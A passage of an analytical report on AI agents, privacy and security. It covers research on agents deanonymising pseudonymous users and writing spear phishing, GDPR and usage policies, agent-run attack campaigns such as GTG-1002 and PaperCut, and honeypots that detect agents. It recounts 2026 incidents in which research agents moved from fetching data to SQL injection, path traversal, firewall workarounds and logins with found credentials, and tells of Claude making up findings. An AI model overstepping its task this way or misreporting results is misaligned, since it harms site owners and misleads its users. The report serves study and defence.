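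For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues built a pipeline that turns posts into short profiles, shortlists the most similar candidates, and uses a reasoning model to pick one and rate its confidence. They tested it by matching 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, it matched 45.1% of the LinkedIn profiles. The best-known older method, which Narayanan and Shmatikov had used to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, matched 0.1% when adapted to this task.

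The pipeline also did better when people had disclosed more. In a test on Reddit users who discuss films, the researchers split each person's posts into two accounts and tried to match them. At 90% precision, meaning that 90% of its answers were right, the pipeline matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both accounts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In most of these tests, every target had a match somewhere in the pool. Real searches are harder because many targets have none, and each of them is a chance to name a stranger. If π is the share of targets with a match, then

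precision = πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

where T is the share of matchable targets the system names correctly, W is the share of matchable targets it names wrongly, and F is the share of unmatchable targets for whom it gives a name anyway. Take invented values of 50% for T and 1% for both W and F. If everyone has a match, 98% of the names are right. If only one target in 100 has a match, precision falls to 33%, and two out of three names belong to the wrong person.

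An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their pipeline could still find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision. They say the estimate varies a lot at such low rates.

Wen and Li (2026) compared 15 model configurations in *AgentDoxx*. They generated 822 fictional interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, removed the direct identifiers, and told the models to identify the speakers. The best five configurations identified 47% to 48% of them. With web search off, three models whose weights anyone can download identified 15% to 28%, using only what they had learned in training. Those models didn't even read a stored record, so a rule restricting contact with other people's systems wouldn't have prevented the identifications.

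Only 18% to 45% of all the names suggested by the six strongest configurations with search were right, although this rose to between 89% and 97% for names marked as high-confidence. Wen and Li also examined all 1,250 real interviews in the Anthropic collection and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. This rate is probably a better guide to the risk for an ordinary interviewee than 48%, but they can't know how many matches they missed without a list of participants.

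Agents can also identify people when nobody has asked them to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models two ten-row tables, one of them anonymised, with exactly one person in both. The user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Across 60 cases per model, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person 77% of the time, o4-mini 40% and GPT-5 13%. The rates would probably be lower with real data, which would contain many more rows and near-duplicates.

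Language models can infer private facts about people without knowing their names. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and had them guess traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Human readers had determined the correct answers from the same profiles, so the score partly measures agreement with those readers.

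### Compiling material for phishing

Spear phishing is fraudulent email that uses details about its target to win their trust. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, collected 3,268 posts from 200 public Instagram accounts and had models write about 18,000 emails based on them. Participants in a user study found these less suspicious than real phishing emails. The researchers sent none to the account holders, so the study did not measure how often targets would click.

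Each email typically contained only one or two facts about the target, and the model invented most of the other names and places. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues estimate that 10 to 15 posts per person are enough. Limiting the size of the profiles agents may compile would therefore do little to prevent phishing.

In phishing, the accuracy of personal details seems to matter more than their quantity. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 American workers to rate phishing emails with up to four levels of detail about their jobs. Each added level raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). Incorrect details made people suspicious. The participants had supplied the details themselves and knew that the emails were simulated, so the results show how much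 accurate information helps an attacker but not how easily an agent can find it.

An earlier experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, measured clicks among 101 recruits who expected marketing emails. An agent searched the web for information about each person it was going to email. Its profiles were accurate in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), 54% of recipients clicked on the automated emails, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54% figure has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The participants had also given their university and field, which made the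 agent's search easier.

Contact details are harder to collect accurately. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that a 2025 system by Kim and colleagues collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%.

### Contextual integrity

Marta could have a privacy complaint even though everything she posted was public, according to an influential account that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in "Privacy as Contextual Integrity" (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). In her view, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the setting it came from. A description of a flow must specify five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. For example, suppose a patient tells a doctor about her depression in confidence, and the doctor tells the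 patient's employer. The information is the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow breaks the norms of medicine.

Aggregation is a hard case for this account. The orchestra published its programme for anyone to read, and Marta wrote her posts for anyone who visited the forum. Each flow of information, on its own, seems to respect its terms. Someone defending the manager could say that he only read three public pages.

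The connection between the account and Marta is best treated as new information, because no page contained the statement "reed_warbler is Marta". The agent produced it and sent it to her employer, so this flow of information has its own sender, recipient and terms. The forum's norms let strangers discuss their health under invented names on the understanding that nobody will bring the discussion into their workplaces. Sending the connection to Marta's employer clearly breaches those norms, even though all the information used to make it was public.

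Nissenbaum argues that a breach can be justified if the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting, or wider moral and political values, better than the old practice did. If reed_warbler were a hospital director posting fake praise of his own hospital, patients would have a good reason to learn his name.

The theory is less useful as an instruction to an agent. People disagree about a forum's norms, and if unmasking became common, users might come to expect it, which would weaken the norm that protects Marta. The agent often can't tell who will receive its answer. But it can usually tell when it is about to connect a pseudonym with a name or move health information from one setting to another, and those are good moments to stop and ask.

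### European law on data that is already public

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies to personal data that has been made public. It covers any information about an identifiable person, and collecting or combining such information counts as processing, which requires a legal basis. An organisation that gathers public data without consent usually relies on "legitimate interests". It must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the person's own. It must normally inform the person within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort, and the person can object to the processing.

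The EU's Court of Justice recognised the problem of aggregation in *Google Spain* (2014). It reasoned that searching for someone's name gives any user a structured overview of that person that would otherwise be very difficult to assemble. Google could therefore be required to remove a link from the results for a man's name even if the newspaper page it led to lawfully stayed online.

The GDPR has stricter rules for data on matters such as health, politics, religion and sexual orientation. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", but the court reads it narrowly. In 2024 it held that although the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, this did not permit Meta to process other data about it from elsewhere to target advertising. The stricter rules also cover data from which such facts can be inferred. In a 2022 Lithuanian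 case, the court applied them to publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name could reveal sexual orientation. On this approach, it is hard to argue that Marta manifestly made her own depression public by disclosing it under the name reed_warbler.

Language models may also bring more data under the regulation. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. If an agent can name the speaker in a redacted interview for a few dollars, a transcript that its publisher considers anonymous may be personal data. The Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that whether data is personal can depend on who holds it.

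The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. Marta's manager couldn't use this exemption when acting for the hospital. A neighbour who had an agent identify her probably could, if he kept the result to himself rather than publishing it. Marta would then have to rely on other laws, such as those on harassment. Enforcement is uncertain even against companies. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 for building a face-recognition database from public photographs, but the American company disputed that European law applied to it.

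### Developers' clauses on profiling and unmasking

Anthropic's Usage Policy has several clauses on personal information, and they don't all use the same test. The table also includes two rules from the company's older guidance on agents.

| What the clause restricts | What makes it a breach |
|---|---|
| Unmasking people from pseudonymous activity, or compiling dossiers on them | A purpose: to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the person |
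| Building profiles from several sources to sell or disclose | No awareness and agreement from the person, together with a use the policy forbids |
| Tracking a person's online activities, movements or associations | No consent |
| Collecting private information, such as health data or non-public contact details | No permission |
| Scoring people's trustworthiness | No notification or consent |
| Inferring politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data as part of a categorisation system | The act itself |
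| Using agents to profile people by sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances | The act itself |
| Using agents for facial recognition | The act itself |

The policy lists doxxing, which means exposing someone's identity or private details online to harm them, as an example under the first clause, so whether it is prohibited depends on its purpose. Phishing is in a separate list of fraudulent practices, and the policy forbids it outright.

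Suppose the manager asks Claude who reed_warbler is, because he wants to offer her support. If he is sincere, his request might not breach the first clause, although "surveil" is vague and could include reading an employee's posts about her illness. The stricter tracking clause covers monitoring someone's online activities without consent, including through "analysis of previously collected data", which describes level 1 work on stored posts. On a broad reading, this clause would forbid most of what the first appears to allow. Anthropic doesn't explain how to reconcile the two.

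OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, which the company has since replaced, depended less on why the information was gathered. They prohibited aggregating, monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. The word "private" made this rule hard to apply to Marta's case, because each fact about her was public before an agent combined them.

A rule based on the act also has to specify whether it covers assembling information about a person or only disclosing it. Wen and Li added an instruction not to re-identify anyone and reran their test on 143 of the interviews. The average share of correct identifications fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But of the answers that withheld a name, 37% came after the model had already found it, and 58% still described the person in detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody correctly but retrieved the person's name in 62% of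 the interviews. The instruction helped a good deal if the harm lies only in telling the manager, but much less if it also lies in assembling the file, which someone could later read in the agent's logs.

Such instructions can also interfere with legitimate work. When Ko and colleagues told models to protect privacy and then asked them to find a specific person, Claude 4.5's identification rate fell from 98% to 3%, but its task completion score also fell from 0.99 to 0.45. GPT-5's identification rate fell almost as far, while its completion score fell only from 0.87 to 0.82, so the trade-off evidently depends a lot on the model.

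### Legitimate uses and unverified purposes

A ban on all unmasking and profiling would stop some valuable work, such as journalists identifying officials who hide behind false accounts. The GDPR requires member states to make exemptions for journalism where these are necessary for freedom of expression. Anthropic says its surveillance clauses don't prohibit journalism, authorised security research or fraud checks that the customer has agreed to, provided nobody uses these activities for purposes Anthropic forbids.

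Human rights investigators use public videos and posts to identify soldiers who may have committed war crimes. The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley, issued in 2020, sets standards for this work. Investigators should collect only the information they need for a stated purpose, and keep the collection proportionate to that purpose. They should also plan and document their work and assess the risks to the people involved. A court or an editor can later check those records, which most users of an agent could not provide.

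Companies have good reasons to study their own exposure to phishing. A company can authorise tests on its servers because it owns them, but that authority doesn't extend to its employees' private lives. It could tell staff about the exercise, limit the search to work-related information, and have the AI agent report how many direct phone numbers it found without listing them. A file on each employee's family would be hard to justify, even though an attacker might compile one.

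All these exceptions depend on purposes that an agent can rarely confirm. In one of the explicit re-identification requests that Ko and colleagues tested, the user wanted to check for fraud by finding out whether anonymous reviewers were real customers. A seller trying to track down a critic could send the same request as an honest shop. Heiding and colleagues similarly observe that only the sender's intentions distinguish a good phishing email from a legitimate one. The models they used never refused to research a target.

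Splitting the work into steps makes its purpose even harder to see. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably detect deanonymisation, because their pipeline uses summarising, searching and ranking, which ordinary users do every day. Consent is also harder to verify. A developer can ask a server's administrator to prove control by placing a file on the server, but a pseudonymous author can't give comparable proof of consent without revealing who she is.

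Developers could verify some institutions, much as Anthropic and OpenAI verify security teams. But many good investigators are freelancers or volunteers, and a newspaper's employee can stalk someone too. For unverified users, an agent could judge requests by what they would expose. Checking whether a named minister runs a certain account puts few people at risk, while "find out who reed_warbler is" could expose anyone. Under that rule, the agent would refuse some honest users, including a woman trying to identify her anonymous harasser. She has a better claim to the name than most people, and may have no institution to vouch for her.

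## What changes when an AI agent does the scanning?

People tolerate scans partly because a conventional scanner sends the same small request to every address, and a person reads the results later and decides what to do about them. An AI agent can make that decision itself and then send something quite different from the original request. Whether this makes scanning more dangerous depends on how much of the danger came from finding machines.

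### The case that little changes

Finding open ports was already fast and cheap. A language model can't shorten ZMap's 44-minute scan, because the speed of the network link limits it. An agent scanning the internet would run ZMap like everyone else.

Running a scanner continually takes little computing power too. *Bucklog's Machine* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an automated scanning cluster on a single network of 256 addresses in Paris. The cluster produced 13 million sessions in 90 days, and the load on it was barely noticeable. The article appeared on the research site of GreyNoise, a security company that records unsolicited traffic with a worldwide network of sensors.

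Attackers often don't need to scan, since they can look up targets in Shodan or FOFA. Agents do this too. In two well-documented campaigns of 2026, described below, the attackers got targets from FOFA and Netlas, another scanning service.

Most scanning traffic also looks much as it did before. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) published two weeks of logs from one server, and most of the reconnaissance in them was the usual search for badly configured web software and exposed settings files. The new part was a search for AI services, which the server didn't run. A conventional script can do that search, so it doesn't show that an AI was doing the scanning.

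This argument is convincing for levels 1, 3 and 4. A SYN packet places the same burden on its recipient whoever sent it. If agents make a difference, it must come from how they choose the next step, how many of them run at once, or how much their users know.

### The reconnaissance stage of GTG-1002

The best-known example is an espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

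Human operators chose the targets. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software then split the work into small technical tasks, each of which looked harmless by itself, and passed them to several instances of Claude.

Claude did the reconnaissance almost without supervision. It used a browser and other tools to list each target's systems, study how they authenticated users and look for weaknesses. It worked on several targets at once and kept separate records for each. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the internal network and identified the databases and other valuable systems. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source ones, which supports the view that models add little to scanning itself.

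A human had to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation. In Anthropic's illustration of the process, Claude works for one to four hours, writing an exploit and checking the target's responses to see whether it would work. The operator then reviews the results for two to ten minutes. So Claude apparently reached level 5, and perhaps went further, before anyone was asked for approval.

Outsiders questioned the account soon after it came out. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised its lack of technical indicators, such as the attackers' addresses or file fingerprints, which other defenders could have compared with their own logs. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get a model to do so much of what they asked when it often refuses other users' requests or gives them misleading answers.

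The criticism about indicators is fair. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it arrived at its estimate that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It cites the operation's peak speed of several requests per second as proof that the model was acting autonomously, but a simple script can send requests much faster. Anthropic had better evidence in its own records of what the operators asked and what Claude did, but outsiders couldn't inspect them.

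The same document partly addresses Tentler's doubt. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, so they didn't get flawless cooperation either. Claude probably did most of the reconnaissance, but the percentage deserves little weight.

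### Looking and acting in one session

Attacks carried out without a human deciding on each one are older than AI agents. The Carna botnet is an example. But a botnet's software can only follow its author's rules. If an attack fails, the software tries the same thing on the next address.

An agent can change its plan. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found this in the log of a session from 7 May 2026, in which a Chinese-speaking operator gave a task to an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent used FOFA to find 84 installations of Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and checked them with a public tool. One seemed vulnerable, but its settings prevented the attack.

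The agent concluded that Langflow wasn't worth pursuing. It compared the number of installations of ten product families and chose n8n, a popular automation program. FOFA listed 25,209 n8n installations in China. The agent sampled about 100 of the addresses, contacted roughly 40 and found three that ran vulnerable versions. It tried to exploit them but failed because the web forms it needed required a login.

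UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes the campaign as the work of an agent acting on a single human prompt. Unit 42 makes the weaker claim that it could not recover any operator input after the first task. It also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting work in minutes. That estimate is hard to believe, because the agent checked about 40 addresses in the session and an ordinary script could have done the same checks quickly.

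The operator did better without the agent. Working by hand, he took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 machines that used another program. Unit 42 thinks the agent came close to succeeding because only the targets' configuration stopped it, but many attacks fail for that reason.

GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes a later, successful attack on PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing. The attack began on 31 August 2026. The attacker used hundreds of agents, again with a DeepSeek model, and broke into at least 440 installations in 48 countries. Once the full campaign started, the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

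The 26 seconds are weaker evidence of what a model adds than the preparation is, because the attacker already had the exploit and the target list, and a script could have run them just as fast. The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first intrusion in just under four hours, which included comparing versions of PaperCut to develop the exploit. GreyNoise's timeline shows a request for the attacker's permission to continue during that time, so there was still some human involvement.

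The danger for a system's owner is having less time to react. A conventional survey may find a vulnerable server days before anyone attacks it, which gives the owner a chance to install a patch. If the observer can turn a finding into an attack within hours, the owner is less likely to patch the server in time.

The lack of a human decision matters most when the human would have said no. GTG-1002's operators wanted to break in, so their approval protected nobody. But the student who asked when her library bought a book would probably have stopped her agent before it tried a password on the test server.

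### Requests that nobody reviewed

A researcher who uses ZMap knows before the scan starts what it will send. Colleagues can read the code, test the request on their own machines and publish a description of it. If someone complains, the researcher can explain exactly what their machine received. The good-practice lists for scanning depend on this advance knowledge.

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent observes the current state, reasons about it, acts, and uses the result to choose its next action. If an agent has five reasonable choices at each of ten steps, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, possible sequences of requests. A reviewer can read the agent's instructions, restrict its tools and check its log afterwards, but can't examine every sequence in advance.

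Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on security agents and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents "whose authority is bounded or whose behavior is auditable". Their conclusion is about the field as a whole, and mainly about agents built for security work. A shopping assistant with access to one website can do far fewer things its user doesn't expect.

The PaperCut campaign may be an example of agents going beyond their instructions. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China and Brazil. By GreyNoise's count, 20 of the 440 victim installations were in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa, and GreyNoise doesn't know why.

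The attacker used a downloaded database to match addresses to countries. Such databases contain errors, which may explain why the agents contacted the wrong addresses. If so, a conventional scanner using the same database would have contacted them too. The agents may instead have ignored the list, but showing that would require their instructions and logs.

Because an agent chooses each request, it can also be less intrusive than a scanner. The n8n agent contacted about 40 of the 25,209 addresses it could have tried, probably to save computing costs. An agent could also read a notice on a library's home page asking automated visitors to stay away, which ZMap would never read. The flexibility isn't harmful in itself, but the people affected have to trust a choice that nobody has checked.

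### Many agents on one small site

ZMap sends each address one packet, but an agent may send a website dozens of requests, and the server has to do some work for each one. The combined requests from several agents can be too much for a small site even if every agent behaves reasonably.

Suppose a library's catalogue can answer 20 searches per second. A television programme recommends an old book about the region, and viewers ask their agents to find a copy. Each agent sends 40 requests over two minutes, or one every three seconds, which is no faster than an impatient person. If 45 agents start every minute, then 90 are running at any time, and the load is:

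90 agents × 40 requests ÷ 120 seconds = 30 requests per second

The catalogue can't answer a third of these requests. If the agents retry the ones that fail, the load rises further. The usual defence is to limit how many requests each address can send, but that doesn't help much if the agents run on their users' own computers, because each one sends far fewer requests than any sensible limit would allow.

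A crowd of people can also overload a website, but each person might need only five requests to find the book. If 45 people started every minute, the catalogue would receive 3.75 requests per second, which it could easily handle. In this example, the problem is the number of requests each agent makes, and no user can see how many other agents are using the catalogue.

There is little evidence so far that the overload in the library example happens to small sites. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports an analysis by the security company HUMAN Security, which found that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025. Traffic from agents and agentic browsers grew much faster than traffic from crawlers and scrapers but remained a tiny part of the total. More than 95% of AI-driven traffic involved shopping, media or travel, where many sites are built for heavy use. Overload is still a reasonable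 worry because agent traffic is growing quickly.

### Contact the user doesn't know about

Someone who runs ZMap has to choose a port and start the scan, so they know roughly what will happen. But someone who asks an AI agent a question may never find out which systems it contacted. Agents have probed websites even during ordinary research unrelated to security.

Even a skilled operator can lose track of what his agent is doing. The operator in the Unit 42 case sent his agent a command that led it to start a file server. The agent shared his whole home directory, including access keys, lists of targets and the logs of its own attacks, and Unit 42 found them there. He presumably didn't know the files were exposed, since he had taken care to delete his traces elsewhere.

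An agent's summary of what it did is a poor substitute for a log, because it can be wrong even when the user badly wants the truth. Claude told the hacking group GTG-1002 that it had obtained credentials, but they didn't work. A user who only wanted a purchase date would have less reason to check the summary.

People already contact servers without noticing, since opening one web page can send requests to many of them. But those are ordinary requests that the page's owner built in, and the browser doesn't go on to test the servers for flaws.

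Google Cloud has a detection rule that alerts customers when an AI agent running in their account appears to scan ports over short intervals. The rule covers scans of one port on many addresses and scans of many ports on one address. Google rates these alerts as low severity by default.

The rating fits the view that a port scan does little harm by itself. Google Cloud tells customers to look for other alerts from around the same time, which might show that the scan was malicious rather than a failure to follow best practices. But a severity rating mostly helps a customer's security team decide what to look at first, so it doesn't mean that agents may scan strangers' systems.

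The rule also alerts only the customer, not the owner of the scanned system. It covers port scans, so it doesn't cover an agent that sends one web server a level 5 request. Low severity may be right for the scan, but the more worrying request may still go unreported.

### What honeypots and sensors have recorded

Nobody has a reliable count of agent-driven scans. An agent that runs ZMap sends the same packets as a person who runs it, so researchers can't tell from a SYN alone which of the two sent it. They have to draw the sender into a longer exchange first.

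In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) looked for AI agents among attackers by running decoy servers that accepted SSH logins. They hid instructions in the servers' output that a language model might follow but an ordinary script would ignore. They also measured response times, since a person takes longer than a model to read an instruction and type an answer. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents, or roughly one agent per million attempts.

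The rate had hardly changed by December 2025, when Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public dashboard, showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, three of which had passed both tests. Some of the 14 may be the same agent counted more than once, because the dashboard traces them to only seven addresses, two of which account for four attempts each.

There are also good reasons to think the figure is too low. A model trained to ignore hidden instructions wouldn't respond to them. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found such instructions unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5, and warned that the instructions immediately reveal the trap. They also cited an agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt told it what to look for. These servers also recorded attempts to log in, which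 is level 6, so an agent that only read the banner and left would not appear among the 14.

Pasquini and colleagues built subtler decoys. These offer something an attacker wants, such as access keys, but first ask the visitor to name its model or write a short justification, as a real company's system might. The method identifies the model by the name given or, failing that, by the writing style. On two of the decoys, the method picked the right model out of 15 in at least 90% of runs.

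The researchers simulated these attacks with agents they had set up themselves. The result shows that a defender might be able to identify the model behind an attack, but it doesn't measure how many attackers use AI models. Agents told to give a false name usually did, but many could still be identified from their writing if samples from the same model were available for comparison.

Other identifications rely on a visitor's general behaviour. daily.dev summarises an experiment in which a web honeypot received 58 requests in 19 minutes. The researcher concluded that they came from an AI agent because the visitor switched between tools, picked up fake passwords planted in the page and changed strategy partway through. A competent person with a few scripts might do the same. The requests also came through Tor, which hides its users' addresses by having many people share the same exits, so there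 may have been more than one visitor.

Large sensor networks record far more traffic but usually collect less information about each sender. GreyNoise's *Attackers Found the AI Stack. Everything Else Got Worse* (2026), a weekly brief from March, counts 279.5 million sessions, including 51,801 that scanned for Ollama, a program for running language models. These scans again show interest in AI services, but they don't show whether an agent sent the requests. A visitor's declared name is unreliable evidence too, because GreyNoise found scanners at 824 addresses posing as the crawlers of well-known AI companies.

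Scanners of any kind are hard even to count. GreyNoise's *Threat Signals* describes a week in which 242,666 new scanning addresses appeared to be in Hong Kong, nearly half of all the new ones GreyNoise saw. Of these, 99.7% never completed a connection. Half-open scans would produce this pattern, but so would packets with forged sender addresses. If the addresses were forged, the true number of machines could be far smaller.

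The strongest evidence of agent-driven reconnaissance has come from the attackers' side. Anthropic had the records of its own service, and Unit 42 had files that an agent exposed by mistake. GreyNoise's account of the PaperCut campaign also includes events in the attacker's workspace, which wouldn't appear in the victims' logs.

Investigators who can't see that side have to guess. GreyNoise's *99 IPs but a C2 ain’t one* describes intrusions into Check Point security servers in October 2026. The company believes the attacker used language models for scanning and other work, partly because some odd delays and repeated steps looked like an agent's mistakes. But people make those mistakes too, and GreyNoise also saw signs of a person typing commands.

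## How have agents moved from fetching public data to probing websites?

In 2026, AI agents looking up public statistics tried to break into several of the websites that published them. Most attempts failed, but in June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. None of these agents seems to have had a security task. They began with requests any visitor might send, and some moved on to probes when those requests failed.

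Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab in San Francisco, found traces of many of these agents in the public records of two web services. In July, OpenAI's agents went well beyond observation and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI later found more such agents while reviewing its own training and testing. The table lists the main incidents and the highest level of contact the agents reached in each.

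| Target | Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Highest level | Who ran the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | Requested data, then tested for flaws | 5 | Not established |
| Data USA | 28 May | Requested data, then tested for flaws | 5 | OpenAI, according to Transluce |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Searched old divorce records and tested for flaws | 5 | Not established |
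| US Education Department | 17 June | Made over 200,000 requests, including one failed injection attempt | 5 | OpenAI, according to Transluce |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Ran instructions on the server, opened non-public files, wrote files | 7 | OpenAI, which confirmed it |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Tested for flaws, then took a public file from another server | 5 | OpenAI, according to Transluce |
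| US Census Bureau | Summer | Logged in with credentials found online | 6 | OpenAI, which confirmed it |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Summer | Copied public pages and shared some of the contents on a forum | 4 | OpenAI, which confirmed it |

Failed attacks are hard to place on the scale. Many websites turn a visitor's input into a database query, and in an SQL injection the visitor adds database commands to that input, hoping the database will run them. On a vulnerable site, one such request can return data that the site's filters should hold back, which is level 7 contact. The same request only tests the software, which is level 5, if the site handles the input properly. The agent can't know in advance which will happen. The table classifies requests by what happened, so it understates what the agents attempted.

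### Requests sent through other people's services

urlquery.net is a free service that checks any web address a user submits. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, a report for Transluce, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the service's public records. They found tens of thousands of requests that had apparently come from agents, and concluded that the agents were using the service to get around limits on their internet access. The clear cases ran from 6 March to 16 September 2026.

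A week later the same team published a second investigation, which also drew on Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents using the archive's save feature to send requests to government sites in both countries and read the results.

The table ranks these requests by their content because the agent decides what they contain, and a checking service will send an injection attempt just as it would an ordinary page request. If the table ranked them by route, they would be level 2 contact, because a third party sends the traffic.

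The route still mattered to the websites' owners, because their logs would have shown the address of the checking service or the archive, with nothing to connect the visit to an AI developer. Research scanners are supposed to identify themselves and accept refusals, but these owners would not have known whom to refuse. The archive, run by a Portuguese public foundation, also relayed a great deal of traffic that had little to do with preserving web pages.

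### From an error to a probe

In the earliest clear case, on 6 March, an agent sought Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It first requested the data directly. When that failed, it tried a service that converts web pages into text, and then a more elaborate workaround. Cable and colleagues don't list this among the hacking attempts, so the agent seems to have gone no further than working around the obstacle.

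By late May, agents were doing more than fetching public data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* describes three sites where agents tried to retrieve data, ran into errors, and then looked for vulnerabilities that might give them access.

The agents tried SQL injection and path traversal at the University of New Mexico's digital library. Path traversal requests files outside a server's public folder, and a request of this kind led to Daniel Cuthbert's conviction. The agents also probed the interface that supplies the charts on Data USA, which gives free public access to American government data. Cable and colleagues found only a few such probes at each site and no sign that any had worked.

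The third site belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency that publishes health statistics. A firewall run by the internet company Cloudflare blocked the agents' first attempts to get a file, and then their attempts to exploit a flaw. The agents instead got the file from the institute's pre-production server, where organisations normally test changes before publishing them.

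The usual sequence is therefore an ordinary request, an error or a block, a workaround and then a probe, but the last two can come in either order. In the Australian case, the workaround came last and was the step that succeeded.

A person collecting the same statistics might also reload the page, look for a copy elsewhere and perhaps try an older address, but she would then probably email the institute rather than probe the site. An agent working through a test question usually can't wait two days for a reply, so it must either give up or try something more forceful.

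The pre-production download is the hardest of these actions to judge. It counts as level 4 contact because the file was public and the server sent it on request. The institute also bears some responsibility for leaving a pre-production server open to strangers, as the library in the earlier example did with its test catalogue. But the agents had already encountered the firewall, which was there to keep automated visitors out, and the levels don't take into account whether the owner has refused access.

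### The Education Department and the Canadian archives

On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to the US Education Department's Civil Rights Data Collection, which publishes statistics about schools. That averages about 2.3 requests per second over a full day, which a large government site should be able to handle.

One of these requests was a failed SQL injection attempt. In the 40 seconds before it, the agents sent a series of odd values for the state code, including numbers that match no state and an empty value. Cable and colleagues say the purpose of this series is unclear without the agents' reasoning. The agents may have been testing how the site handled bad input, or clumsily searching for a value that would return every state at once, in which case the injection was their next guess.

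The Canadian case was smaller. On 28 May and 9 June, Arquivo.pt captured 899 requests to the collection search of Library and Archives Canada, all related to divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen (1.4%) carried attack payloads, meaning input designed to trigger a flaw.

Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say* lists the types of probe as SQL injection, cross-site scripting and attempts to switch on a debugging mode. SQL injection could conceivably have returned the records, and a debugging mode might have explained why a search had failed. But cross-site scripting makes a site deliver an attacker's code to other visitors, which would not help find a divorce from 1907. The agents may have been running a standard list of vulnerability tests without considering which of them could help.

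In both cases, the probes were a tiny share of the traffic. An administrator watching the totals would have noticed 200,000 requests but could easily have missed the most important one.

### Why the tasks look like ordinary research

The best evidence of what the agents were meant to do comes from the Education Department's site. Google publishes DeepSearchQA, a set of web research questions for testing AI systems. One question asks which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18. The requests used the site's codes for that school year, race-based bullying and those four states.

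More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a label beginning with "oai". Of these, 99.6% used the combination of codes that fits the question, so the agents were very likely working on it.

An agent needs eight numbers to answer the question, two for each of four states, but the agents sent more than 200,000 requests. They used some to work out the site's codes, often by trying numbers in order, as in changing catalogue record 1041 to 1042. That can't account for all the requests. There were probably so many because a great many agents attempted the same question. This is normal in training, where a developer has a model try a question repeatedly and reinforces the attempts that end in a right answer.

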